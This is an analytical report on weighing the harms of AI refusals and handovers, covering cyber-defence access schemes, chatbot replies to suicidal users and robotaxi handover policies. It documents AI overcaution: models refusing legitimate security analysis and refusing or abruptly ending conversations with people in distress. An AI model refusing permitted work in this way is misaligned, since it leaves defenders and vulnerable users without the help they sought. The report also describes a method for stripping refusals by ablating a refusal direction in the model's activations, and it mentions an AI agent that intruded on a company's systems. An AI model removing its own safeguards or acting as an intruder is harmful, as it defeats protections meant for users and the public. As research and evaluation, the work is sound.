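According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April 2026. It also released a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often. TestingCatalog reported that this version can help analysts examine a compiled program for malware without its source code, and that individuals can apply through ChatGPT.

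OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, a page for vetted businesses and security practitioners, asks applicants to provide extra identification and explain how they will use the models. It acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse. The introduction to the form gives no target time for a decision and warns that incomplete answers may cause delays. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack, so the access could help with later repairs but not with the blocked analysis.

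Anthropic had a similar scheme at the time of the intrusion. The mid-July version of its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* set a target of two business days for a decision. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, when it cut off the intruder, the target would have been Wednesday 15 July, whereas GLM-5.2 did the analysis in hours. Approval would also have covered Opus but not Fable, the other model that had refused. Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked.

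In October 2026 Anthropic divided the scheme into three levels. An early version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave seven business days as the target for a decision. By December, Anthropic had set a separate target for each level:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
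| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the development of attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | None |

The division is sensible because most defenders need only Defense Access. Someone investigating a break-in doesn't have to wait for the lengthy checks that Anthropic applies to people who build attack tools. Everyday tasks such as patching known faults and sorting security alerts need no approval.

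Two days is still a long time during an intrusion. The agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's instructions list no faster route for an organisation already under attack. Applicants have to prove their identity, and organisations must supply details such as a business registration number. They also have to confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. On many products, an administrator then has to turn on the access. These conditions are reasonable for access to a powerful tool, but they are hard to meet while staff are locking accounts and don't know which of their own credentials to trust.

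Many companies respond to a break-in by calling in a specialist firm, and the scheme is poorly suited to this. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs a further approval, which has a target turnaround of about a week. A specialist could therefore start work at once in July only if it had obtained this approval before the client called.

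Data retention is another difficulty. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep what they submit so that it can watch for misuse. This makes the scheme safer for everyone else, but the logs of a break-in often contain live passwords and customers' details. Hugging Face considered it a benefit that none of this material left its own machines.

An October version of the rules lists several grounds for excluding defenders, including the laws of the country where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These limits are understandable because a government could use the same tools for attack, but a hospital network in an excluded country faces the same ransomware as one elsewhere.

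For a company that does qualify, the scheme works best when arranged before an attack. Lee writes in his account for SANS, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises teams to try their hosted model on real malicious files before they need it and to keep a local model as well. Such a test would also reveal any blocks that remain after approval, so the team would lose an afternoon to them rather than time during an emergency.

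## Refusals to people in distress

A security team can usually try another tool if a model refuses its request, but a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have turned to it because nobody else was available. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*). With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people.

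Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts. People often turned to a chatbot because they couldn't reach a professional or didn't want to burden friends. A chatbot that tells such a person to contact a professional or a friend is recommending help they may already have ruled out.

### Declining, ending and referring

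A chatbot can respond to a user's suicidal thoughts in several cautious ways. It can decline to give information that someone could use to hurt themselves. It can end the conversation, or reply so generically that the conversation is effectively over. It can also refer the person elsewhere, usually by giving a crisis line number. A single reply may combine all of these.

Ending the conversation or referring the person elsewhere is a handover, because the help now has to come from someone else. Declining to give dangerous information is not, because the chatbot can keep talking. If the person calls a crisis line and a trained counsellor answers, the receiver is probably better placed to help than the chatbot. But the person may close the app and contact nobody, in which case the receiver is the person in distress, who has to cope alone. The chatbot's record looks the same in both cases, since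 it gave the recommended number and no harmful advice.

### What users and clinicians report

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals feel to people who use language models for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

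Survey participants read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, with 4 as the midpoint. Together, the two groups rated long-term effects (4.07) better than short-term ones (3.49). These averages are close to neutral, although the accounts came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Opinions varied widely within each group, so a sample of 53 can't establish that professionals see refusals more favourably than users.

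In the interviews, users described a refusal as losing something that had seemed to be on their side. One man said he felt he "was losing a friend". Another user was chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age when a notice appeared saying that the chatbot could not give medical advice. A third came to accept that the refusal was only a safety measure, but still felt that nobody could help.

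Whether a referral helped depended partly on what help was within reach. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. Another user avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she feared police might come to her home. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines may send emergency services without the caller's consent if they believe the danger is imminent.

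The professionals recognised the problem, and one said that a bare crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". But they generally still favoured referral, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's words. One psychologist concluded that it is best "to just defer in that moment".

These interviews show how a refusal can hurt someone, but not how often that happens. The participants volunteered, and many of the refusals they discussed had nothing to do with suicide. One was about an angry letter to a stranger, and another was about a religious ritual.

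### The tone of a refusal

Some of the hurt users described came from the wording of refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests on 14 subjects to 16 models and classified the 3,200 results. When models refused requests about suicide and self-harm, they expressed more empathy, apologised more and condemned the request less often than on any other group of subjects. Even so, about 40 per cent of these refusals explicitly presented the request or its purpose as wrong, which the researchers call a negative stance.

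Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, because people with suicidal thoughts are often already ashamed. However, the researchers defined a negative stance broadly enough to include a reply that calls self-harm destructive but is otherwise kind and offers help. They did not test how users react to such wording.

Only 15 of the 200 requests concerned suicide or self-harm, and these asked for harmful content. Someone who writes that they can't go on has not asked for anything harmful, so a model might respond to them quite differently.

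The models also apologised less over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals across all subjects, while those released by early 2026 did so in 4 per cent or fewer. Li and colleagues found that other signs of warmth had not consistently replaced the apologies, though an apology may mean little to a person in crisis.

The models refused about 91 per cent of the requests about suicide and self-harm and at least partly complied with the rest. A firmer limit might prevent that compliance, but a gentler tone would not.

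### Why models refuse when someone discloses suicidal thoughts

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,250 social-media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to help, only referred the person elsewhere, or offered sympathy so general that it could have followed almost any post.

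Refusing to engage with a disclosure is a serious problem in some models and rare in others. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21 to 28 per cent of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10 to 19 per cent, GPT-4o-mini 3 to 7 per cent, and the other five models fewer than 3 per cent.

A reply that engages with the person can still be bad. Goel and colleagues had another language model check every reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, giving false information or agreeing with harmful beliefs. They then repeated the test, adding to the tested model's instructions either labels describing the suicidal themes in the post or a protocol that clinicians had helped to write. The table shows the results for four models on the Reddit posts.

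| Model | Refused, no extra instructions | Refused, with protocol | At least one fault, no extra instructions | At least one fault, with labels | At least one fault, with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 10.7% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 1.4% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 0.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

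The labels made some models refuse less often but did not improve their replies. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9 to 1.2 per cent, while the share of its replies with a fault rose by 16 percentage points. The protocol reduced both refusals and faulty replies.

To find out what triggers the refusals, the researchers examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and subtracted one average from the other:

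d = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

The result, d, is a direction associated with refusing. It also predicted which suicide disclosures a model refused, which it should not do if those disclosures had nothing in common with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked an explicitly refused post above an answered one 88 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In Phi-4-mini, it did so 73 to 90 per cent of the time.

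The researchers then removed this direction from the activations while the models were replying:

h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂,

where h is the original activations and d̂ is d scaled to a length of one. The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest alone. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 34 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Removing a random direction only lowered it to 31 per cent. So the mechanism that makes a model refuse a request for, say, malware also contributes to its refusing a person who is asking for support. Security requests seem to suffer from a similar confusion, as the study of student defenders suggested.

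But removing the mechanism made the replies worse, even though a count of refusals alone would have shown a large improvement. The share of replies with at least one fault rose from 48 to 72 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45 to 71 per cent in Phi-4-mini. Both models also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm.

For someone in crisis, the protocol tells the model to express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, give the numbers for emergency services and 988, and encourage the person to contact someone they trust who can be with them. The model then ends by asking whether the person is safe now and able to contact one of these people or services. The protocol forbids counselling and general advice, so the replies with the fewest faults were still handovers, but the model responded to the person first and then checked whether the handover was likely to work.

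The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The protocol and the list of faults partly overlap, so a model that follows the protocol may score well partly because it has been told what a good reply contains. Each model also replied only once, to a post written for other people. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a reply would lead anyone to seek help.

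### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In a December 2025 concept paper, *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. They call it "secondary" because it comes from the protective measure and adds to the distress the person already felt. The paper contains no measurements. Its main illustration is one anonymous post by a user who had felt completely understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation.

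Ni and Yang argue by analogy with therapy. A therapist may not ethically drop a client without a transition, because the client may feel abandoned and stop trusting anyone who offers help. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist and has no professional duties, but they argue that a user who has confided in a chatbot for weeks may experience an abrupt ending in much the same way. This is plausible and fits what Tang's participants described. But to show that abrupt refusals cause additional harm, researchers would have to separate the effects of the refusal from those of the distress that led to the conversation.

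Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot end the conversation gradually instead. It would explain its limits before any crisis arose. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain in plain words which rule applied, and offer two to four options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would then check that the plan suited the person and invite them to come back. Ni and Yang want randomised trials of this procedure, partly because they think the extra steps could prolong a high-risk conversation that the safety rules were meant to stop.

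*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have an incentive to limit their own liability, so they use refusals and standard referrals that leave users without help when they most need it. In the terms used earlier, such a reply lowers system-attributed risk and may raise net risk. The paper proposes a better approach, modelled on the training that teachers and religious leaders receive to recognise a crisis, talk to the person and connect them with care.

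The paper, an opinion piece, suggests protecting developers from some liability if their chatbots follow agreed guidelines. Several of its authors worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot and could benefit from that protection. The paper also concedes a good deal to the other side, accepting that a chatbot should recommend emergency care even when the user objects and that young children need stricter safeguards than adults.

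### Whether anyone receives the person

Research on crisis care gives some idea of how often a referral leads to help. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies, several of which followed callers after a crisis line referred them to further care. Two smaller pieces of evidence come from *Evaluation of a brief intervention*, about a clinic that received patients mainly from a crisis team, and *The impact of structured care versus usual care on service uptake*, about distressed callers to a cancer helpline.

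| Who made the referral | What the person did next | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US crisis lines, 2003–04 | Made or kept a mental health appointment within about two weeks | 33% |
| US national crisis line, 2006–07 | Followed up the referral within about two weeks | 42% |
| US Veterans Crisis Line, 2010 | Attended the veterans' health service within seven days | 71% of new patients, 91% of existing ones |
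| Mainly a crisis team, with an appointment offered | Attended at least one session | 84% |
| Cancer helpline | Used the service offered | 39% of patients, 28% of carers |

The highest rates come from services linked to the places they referred people to. The Veterans Crisis Line could refer callers to a health system that most of them already used, and the crisis team's patients were offered an appointment, usually within a week. But the veterans' rate may be high partly because they already had a doctor. In the national crisis-line study, 77 per cent of callers already in treatment followed up their referral, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

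*Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care* describes a "warm handoff", in which a doctor introduces the patient to the therapist face to face during the same visit. *Social prescribing for suicide prevention*, a proposal for Australia, contrasts this with "signposting", in which people receive advice and have to act on it alone. It argues that people at risk of suicide need a warm handoff because isolation and lack of trust can keep them from making contact.

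The best figures on direct referral come from outside crisis care. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, a review of help with needs such as childcare and housing, describes a service that switched from indirect to direct referral. The share of patients who reached the recommended organisation then rose from 5 to 75 per cent. In another study, 41 per cent of families connected with an educational service after a direct referral, compared with 18 per cent after an indirect one. But extra support doesn't always help. In a third study, adding an on-site adviser made little difference to how many people used the outside service (21 per cent compared with 17 per cent). The cancer helpline's more structured care made no clear difference either.

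These figures probably overstate the benefit of a chatbot displaying a phone number, because everyone in the crisis-line studies had already called and spoken to a person. Someone who sees a number on a screen still has to call it, and Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that few people do when the number appears out of context.

Crisis lines also vary in quality. In one study that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed, researchers listened to 1,431 crisis calls. Counsellors never asked half the callers about suicidal thoughts, and 16 per cent of the calls fell below minimum standards. In a randomised trial across American crisis lines, callers were more likely to become less suicidal during the call if the counsellor had taken a course in suicide intervention. Hoffberg and colleagues rated most of the research as weak but thought it supported keeping and expanding crisis lines.

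A chatbot could help someone take the first steps toward human support. One professional in Tang's interviews suggested asking whether the person would rather phone 988 or text a crisis service, because making a small choice can lead to action. Another imagined a system that would arrange for a person to call the user back if the user consented. Evidence from other services makes these ideas worth testing, but none of these studies tested them with a chatbot.

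### The case for firm limits

Families and journalists have linked several deaths to long conversations with chatbots. Ajmani and colleagues describe a few publicly documented cases, some of them the subject of legal action, in which teenagers in crisis sought support from a chatbot whose failures may have contributed to serious harm or death. They caution that nobody knows how common such cases are or exactly what caused them. They also cite a test in which GPT-4o missed a thinly disguised sign of suicidal intent and gave dangerous information.

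Long conversations give a chatbot more opportunities to fail. Suppose that one reply in 200 is dangerous and that failures are independent. A person who receives 200 replies then has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. In reality, failures may cluster in particular conversations, in which case most users would see none and a few would see many.

Whether a chatbot should hand someone over depends on how risky it would be to continue. Let r be the chance that a referral reaches someone who can help. Let k be the chance of serious harm if it does, a the chance if the person is left alone, and c the chance if the chatbot keeps talking. Assuming that being alone is more dangerous than getting help, ending the conversation with a referral is safer when

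r > (a − c) / (a − k).

If the risk of harm is 3 in 1,000 for someone left alone, 1 in 1,000 for someone who gets help and 2 in 1,000 for someone who keeps talking to the chatbot, a referral has to succeed more than half the time to reduce harm. At the success rates of 33 or 42 per cent found among crisis-line callers, it would do more harm than good. But if the risk of talking to the chatbot is 4 in 1,000, the chatbot should stop even if nobody else takes over, because continuing is more dangerous than leaving the person alone. These risks are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Much of the disagreement about refusals is over whether talking to the chatbot is more or less dangerous than being alone, which probably differs between models and between users.

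The formula also assumes that a chatbot must either keep talking or refer the person elsewhere. A chatbot that gives a crisis line's number and keeps talking until the person has reached the line may avoid some of the risks of each. Clinicians have reason to be wary of relying on this, because a model that sounds caring can still misjudge how much danger someone is in.

Regulators have reasons to prefer a fixed rule too. California's SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to report on how they use their protocols. An inspector can check whether a chatbot gave the number much more easily than they can judge the quality of a supportive conversation. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage the standard messages that their participants found dismissive. But the referral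 requirement does not oblige a chatbot to stop talking, so a company could comply and still help the user make the call.

### What happens after the refusal

None of these chatbot studies measured what happened to people after a refusal. They recorded how users remember refusals, how models word them and what triggers them, but not how many people called the number, how many got an answer, or how many were safer the next day than they would have been if the chatbot had kept talking. Some of Tang's participants described what they did next, but six interviews are too few to estimate a rate.

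Crisis lines have shown that follow-up is possible. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports on an attempt in China to follow 2,000 young people for a year after they called a hotline. The researchers reached 1,656 of them at least once, and 278 of those had carried out a suicidal act. The callers they could not reach were more likely to have reported strong suicidal intent at the start of the call, so the true rate may have been higher. A study of chatbot users could easily have the same problem, because people who never reply to a follow-up message may include those the referral failed to help.

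## How to measure net risk

Researchers calculating net risk can observe only what happened under the actual policy, and often only part of that. They have to estimate what would have happened under the alternative, and the estimate depends on choices they should make before looking at the data.

### Five choices to make before counting

| Choice | A car that hands over at roadworks | A chatbot that refuses to analyse malware |
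|---|---|---|
| Alternative policy | The car slows to 60 km/h and keeps control | The chatbot explains the code but won't improve it |
| People affected | Occupants, road workers, people in nearby vehicles | The user, the user's customers, an attacker's possible victims |
| Harms | Deaths, injuries, damage, delays to emergency vehicles | Damage from break-ins, lost working time |
| Follow-up period | Until the trip ends | 30 days after the request |
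| Exposure | Every drive through roadworks, with or without a handover | Every request of this kind, refused or not |

The alternative that a policy is compared with should be something the company could really do. The same handover can look better than one alternative and worse than another, as in the SU7 crash, so a company that chooses the alternative after seeing the results can usually make its policy look good.

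Which harms a study counts matters just as much. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency responses and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A study that counts only injuries would miss both problems.

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or requests received. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American automated vehicles had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But they drove about 3.3 times as far, so the total number of incidents nearly doubled. The rate is more useful to someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, and the total to a city planning its ambulance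 service. (The 2025 mileage is itself an extrapolation, partly from milestones that Waymo announced.)

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This lets it include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but the comparison can't show whether any type of crash is more or less frequent per mile.

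### Counting everyone exposed to the system

Medical trials normally use intention-to-treat analysis, which counts each patient in the group researchers assigned them to, even if the patient stopped taking the drug after a week. Without this method, a drug could look safe because the patients it made ill had stopped taking it and dropped out of the count.

For driver assistance, the same method means counting every crash in cars that have the function, whether the function or the driver was steering. Suppose two groups of drivers cover the same distance on similar roads. The group without driver assistance has 100 crashes. In the other group, the function drives half the distance and has 40 crashes, while the drivers have 70 in the other half. Per mile, the function crashes 20 per cent less often than the unassisted drivers, but the group that has it crashes 10 per cent more often overall.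 Some of those 70 crashes may have followed late handovers, or happened because the drivers had lost practice. An intention-to-treat count includes all of them, so switching the function off just before impact doesn't improve the result.

To include bystanders, researchers would have to collect data by road as well as by car. They could compare streets that have many robotaxis with similar streets that have none, using the total number of crashes and ambulance journey times on each.

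The main weakness of this method is that it dilutes the effect. If drivers use a function for a tenth of their driving and it prevents a fifth of crashes during that time, total crashes fall by only 2 per cent. Researchers would need roughly 40,000 crashes in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. The groups may also differ in other ways, because people choose which cars they drive and companies choose which cities to operate in.

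### What Waymo's crash comparison covers

Waymo's comparison with human drivers comes fairly close to an intention-to-treat count, since its taxis carry no driver who could take over before a crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed version the company lists, analysed 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

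Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. The figures below cover 170.7 million miles up to December 2025 and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |

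By September 2026 the distance had reached 271 million miles, and Waymo put the difference at 841 fewer injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*).

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the injury benchmark by almost half. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 per cent.

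Researchers outside Waymo also found a large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged from descriptions of driverless crashes which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles.

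The two sources differ most in San Francisco. The institute found a 35 per cent lower crash rate there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Both can be correct because they use different outcomes, periods and benchmarks. A claim that Waymo is safer by some percentage means little unless it specifies the outcome.

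Neither comparison would count a delayed ambulance, since no one has crashed. If a vehicle hit a stationary Waymo and someone was hurt, the company's injury figures would include the crash. But if a driver swerved around the Waymo and hit a cyclist, the figures would leave the crash out. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even those it has reported to NHTSA because the car allegedly contributed.

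Waymo has a good reason to exclude crashes in which its car made no contact. Police records don't list human-driven cars that made no contact, so including such crashes only for Waymo would make the comparison unfair. Human drivers also block ambulances and make others swerve, so the omission could favour either side.

The omission is very unlikely to reverse the overall result. Up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had about 120 injury crashes, 544 fewer than the benchmark. To cancel that difference, they would have had to cause more than four uncounted injury crashes for every counted one, beyond those that human drivers cause in the same way. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven ones, so the cars' caution does not seem to have made such collisions more common.

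However, all these comparisons are with human drivers. They show that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would, but not whether Waymo should have its cars wait at dark traffic lights. Answering that question requires comparing two versions of the same service.

### Following each handover for longer

A company could instead follow every handover and count the harm over several periods. In the invented example below, a company records 100,000 handovers to drivers, and ordinary driving at 30 mph (48 km/h) leads to four crashes per million miles. That rate gives the number of crashes to expect in the same amount of time without a handover.

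| Time since the handover | Crashes so far | Expected anyway | Extra crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4 | 0.02 | about 4 |
| 30 seconds | 11 | 0.1 | about 11 |
| 5 minutes | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 19 | 6 | 13 |

A company that stopped counting after five seconds would miss 9 of the 13 extra crashes. After five minutes the total keeps rising but the number of extra crashes doesn't, which suggests that the effect of the handover has worn off. Publishing the whole table would avoid much of the argument over which attribution window to use.

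The expected number of crashes is hard to estimate. Cars hand over control in fog and roadworks, where people crash more often anyway, so comparing handovers with ordinary driving would attribute to the handover some crashes caused by the conditions. Even with a well-matched comparison, the table shows only how dangerous the minutes after a handover are, not how many crashes there would have been if the software had kept driving. If there would have been 50, then 13 extra crashes would be a good result.

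### Replaying events in simulation

Simulation can estimate what the software would have done. Engineers load the recording of a drive into a simulator, remove the handover and let the software continue. They repeat this many times with small changes in speed and in other people's behaviour. The share of runs that end in a crash estimates p in the total-harm formula, the system's chance of causing harm. Investigators similarly simulated Air France 447 without the pilot's control inputs.

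Some versions also simulate the human, so the result depends on which human the engineers model. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already watching the hazard. This is a demanding standard for software, but using the same model to judge a handover to someone who has just looked up from a phone would make the handover look much safer than it is.

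A replay also becomes less reliable the further it departs from the recording. Once the simulated car takes a different path, the engineers have to invent what its sensors would have detected and how other drivers would have reacted. The company usually owns both the software and the recordings, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. One way to test a simulator is to run it on drives where the software kept control. If it predicts crashes in 2 per cent of those drives but they happened in 6 per cent, there is little reason to trust its predictions about handovers.

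### Varying the policy between places

The most convincing evidence would come from changing the policy in some places before others. A company that wanted to drop a confirmation step could introduce the change district by district, in random order. Suppose reports of blocked emergency vehicles fall from 20 to 8 a month in the districts that have the change, and from 20 to 15 in those still waiting for it. The estimated effect is

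(8 − 20) − (15 − 20) = −7 reports a month.

Subtracting the change in the other districts removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole city, such as better weather. A company could vary a threshold in the same way, by having cars in some districts request help at 10 per cent doubt and cars in others at 15 per cent.

A trial should assign the new policy to whole districts rather than to individual cars on the same streets. Stalled robotaxis can block one another, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, so a car under the new policy could get stuck behind one under the old policy and the two would appear equally bad. Districts are still imperfect units, because a city has few of them and traffic crosses their borders.

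Serious harm is also too rare for most trials of this kind to measure. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury in 170.7 million miles, so a trial lasting a few months would have to count more frequent events, such as blocked streets or hard braking, and assume these are correlated with injuries.

Bystanders can't consent to such a trial, which limits what a company may reasonably test. The trial should compare only policies that well-informed people honestly disagree about, and someone outside the company should be able to stop it early. A randomised start date is easier to defend than a deliberately late handover, since most companies introduce changes gradually anyway.

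### Following people after a refusal

A chatbot's logs usually end before the outcome. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked for buying advice. Only 18 contained a relevant follow-up, and no one clearly stated that they had bought something or given up. According to the paper, this does not mean the purchase rate was zero. Similarly, a user who stops replying after a refusal may have solved the problem or may be in serious trouble.

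A continued conversation isn't a reliable sign of success either. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failure in 30 per cent of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12 per cent of those without. After a poor answer, people could keep trying, switch to another tool or abandon the task. One participant stopped because further troubleshooting felt like too much work. Neither of these studies examined refusals, but a company that judged its refusals from logs alone would face the same uncertainty.

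A better study would recruit users in advance and ask permission to contact them. Researchers would follow up after each refusal, perhaps a day, a week and a month later, to ask what the person did next and what happened to them. The person might, for example, have given up, found help, used a less restrictive tool or come to harm, or several of these. Records could confirm some answers, such as when a security team locked an intruder out. The refusal studies described earlier did not systematically follow users in this way.

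The study would also need a comparison group. For borderline requests, researchers could randomly assign the model to refuse or to give partial help, then compare outcomes for everyone in each group, including users who went on to another chatbot. Randomly withholding support from people with suicidal thoughts would be unethical, but researchers could compare two replies that both give a crisis line's number, where only one also offers to stay with the person until they get through. They would need clinicians on hand to respond to anyone in danger.

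Missing answers could badly distort the estimate of harm. Suppose 1,000 people meet a refusal, 600 answer the follow-up questions and 30 of those report harm. The true rate could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if none of the other 400 came to harm, to 43 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably nearer the low end, but people who have come to serious harm are less likely to answer. It may therefore be worth spending more on finding the last 100 people who haven't answered than on recruiting another 1,000.

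Such a study would still miss the people a refusal protects. A hospital that escapes an attack because a model declined to write ransomware isn't a user, and the would-be attacker is unlikely to answer the questionnaire honestly. Researchers could estimate this benefit by hiring security experts to attempt the same attack on a test network, with and without the model's help.

### Harms avoided and caused in the San Francisco power cut

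Much of this information is missing even for the power cut of December 2025, which was well documented. The comparison is between Waymo's rule that a car could wait at a dark traffic light for a person's confirmation and a realistic alternative, which is to cross without it. The exposure was 829 cars and more than 7,000 crossings of dark signals.

Most of the known figures below come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's emergency services. The number of stops comes from Waymo.

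| Possible effect | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms avoided** | | |
| Collisions at dark junctions | Nothing | How many the waiting prevented, and how serious they would have been |
| **Harms caused** | | |
| Delayed ambulances | One, by 40 minutes | What happened to the patient |
| Hindered fire crews | Two fires | Any extra damage or injuries |
| Blocked buses and trams | At least seven incidents, with one vehicle delayed by 41 minutes | How many passengers lost time |
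| Dispatchers' time | 31 calls to Waymo, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total | Whether other emergency callers waited longer |
| Crews' time | Staff moved cars in at least four incidents | How long this took |
| General traffic delay | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | How long the stops lasted and how many people they held up |
| Crashes among other vehicles | Nothing | Whether any happened because of a stopped car |

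Counting the unknown entries as zeros would bias the total. Almost all the known entries are harms that the waiting caused, such as a blocked ambulance, because the collisions it prevented leave no record. Someone who added up only the known entries would conclude that the waiting did only harm.

The known entries also include harm that the alternative might not have prevented. The first fire crew met a Waymo car at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before Waymo says requests for confirmation rose sharply. Crossing dark junctions without confirmation might have made no difference to that car. Dispatchers sent the delayed ambulance at 5:14 p.m. and the other fire crew at 5:32 p.m., after the backlog had formed, so the policy more likely caused those two delays. Neither filing gives the reason for each stop.

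SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Calls to 911 were about 40 per cent above average that day, and calls to the fire department 58 per cent. A general rise in emergency calls can't explain most of the sevenfold increase in incidents, although dark streets and heavy traffic would have caused some extra incidents under any policy. The city's count is probably also too low, because staff prioritised running the service over recording problems.

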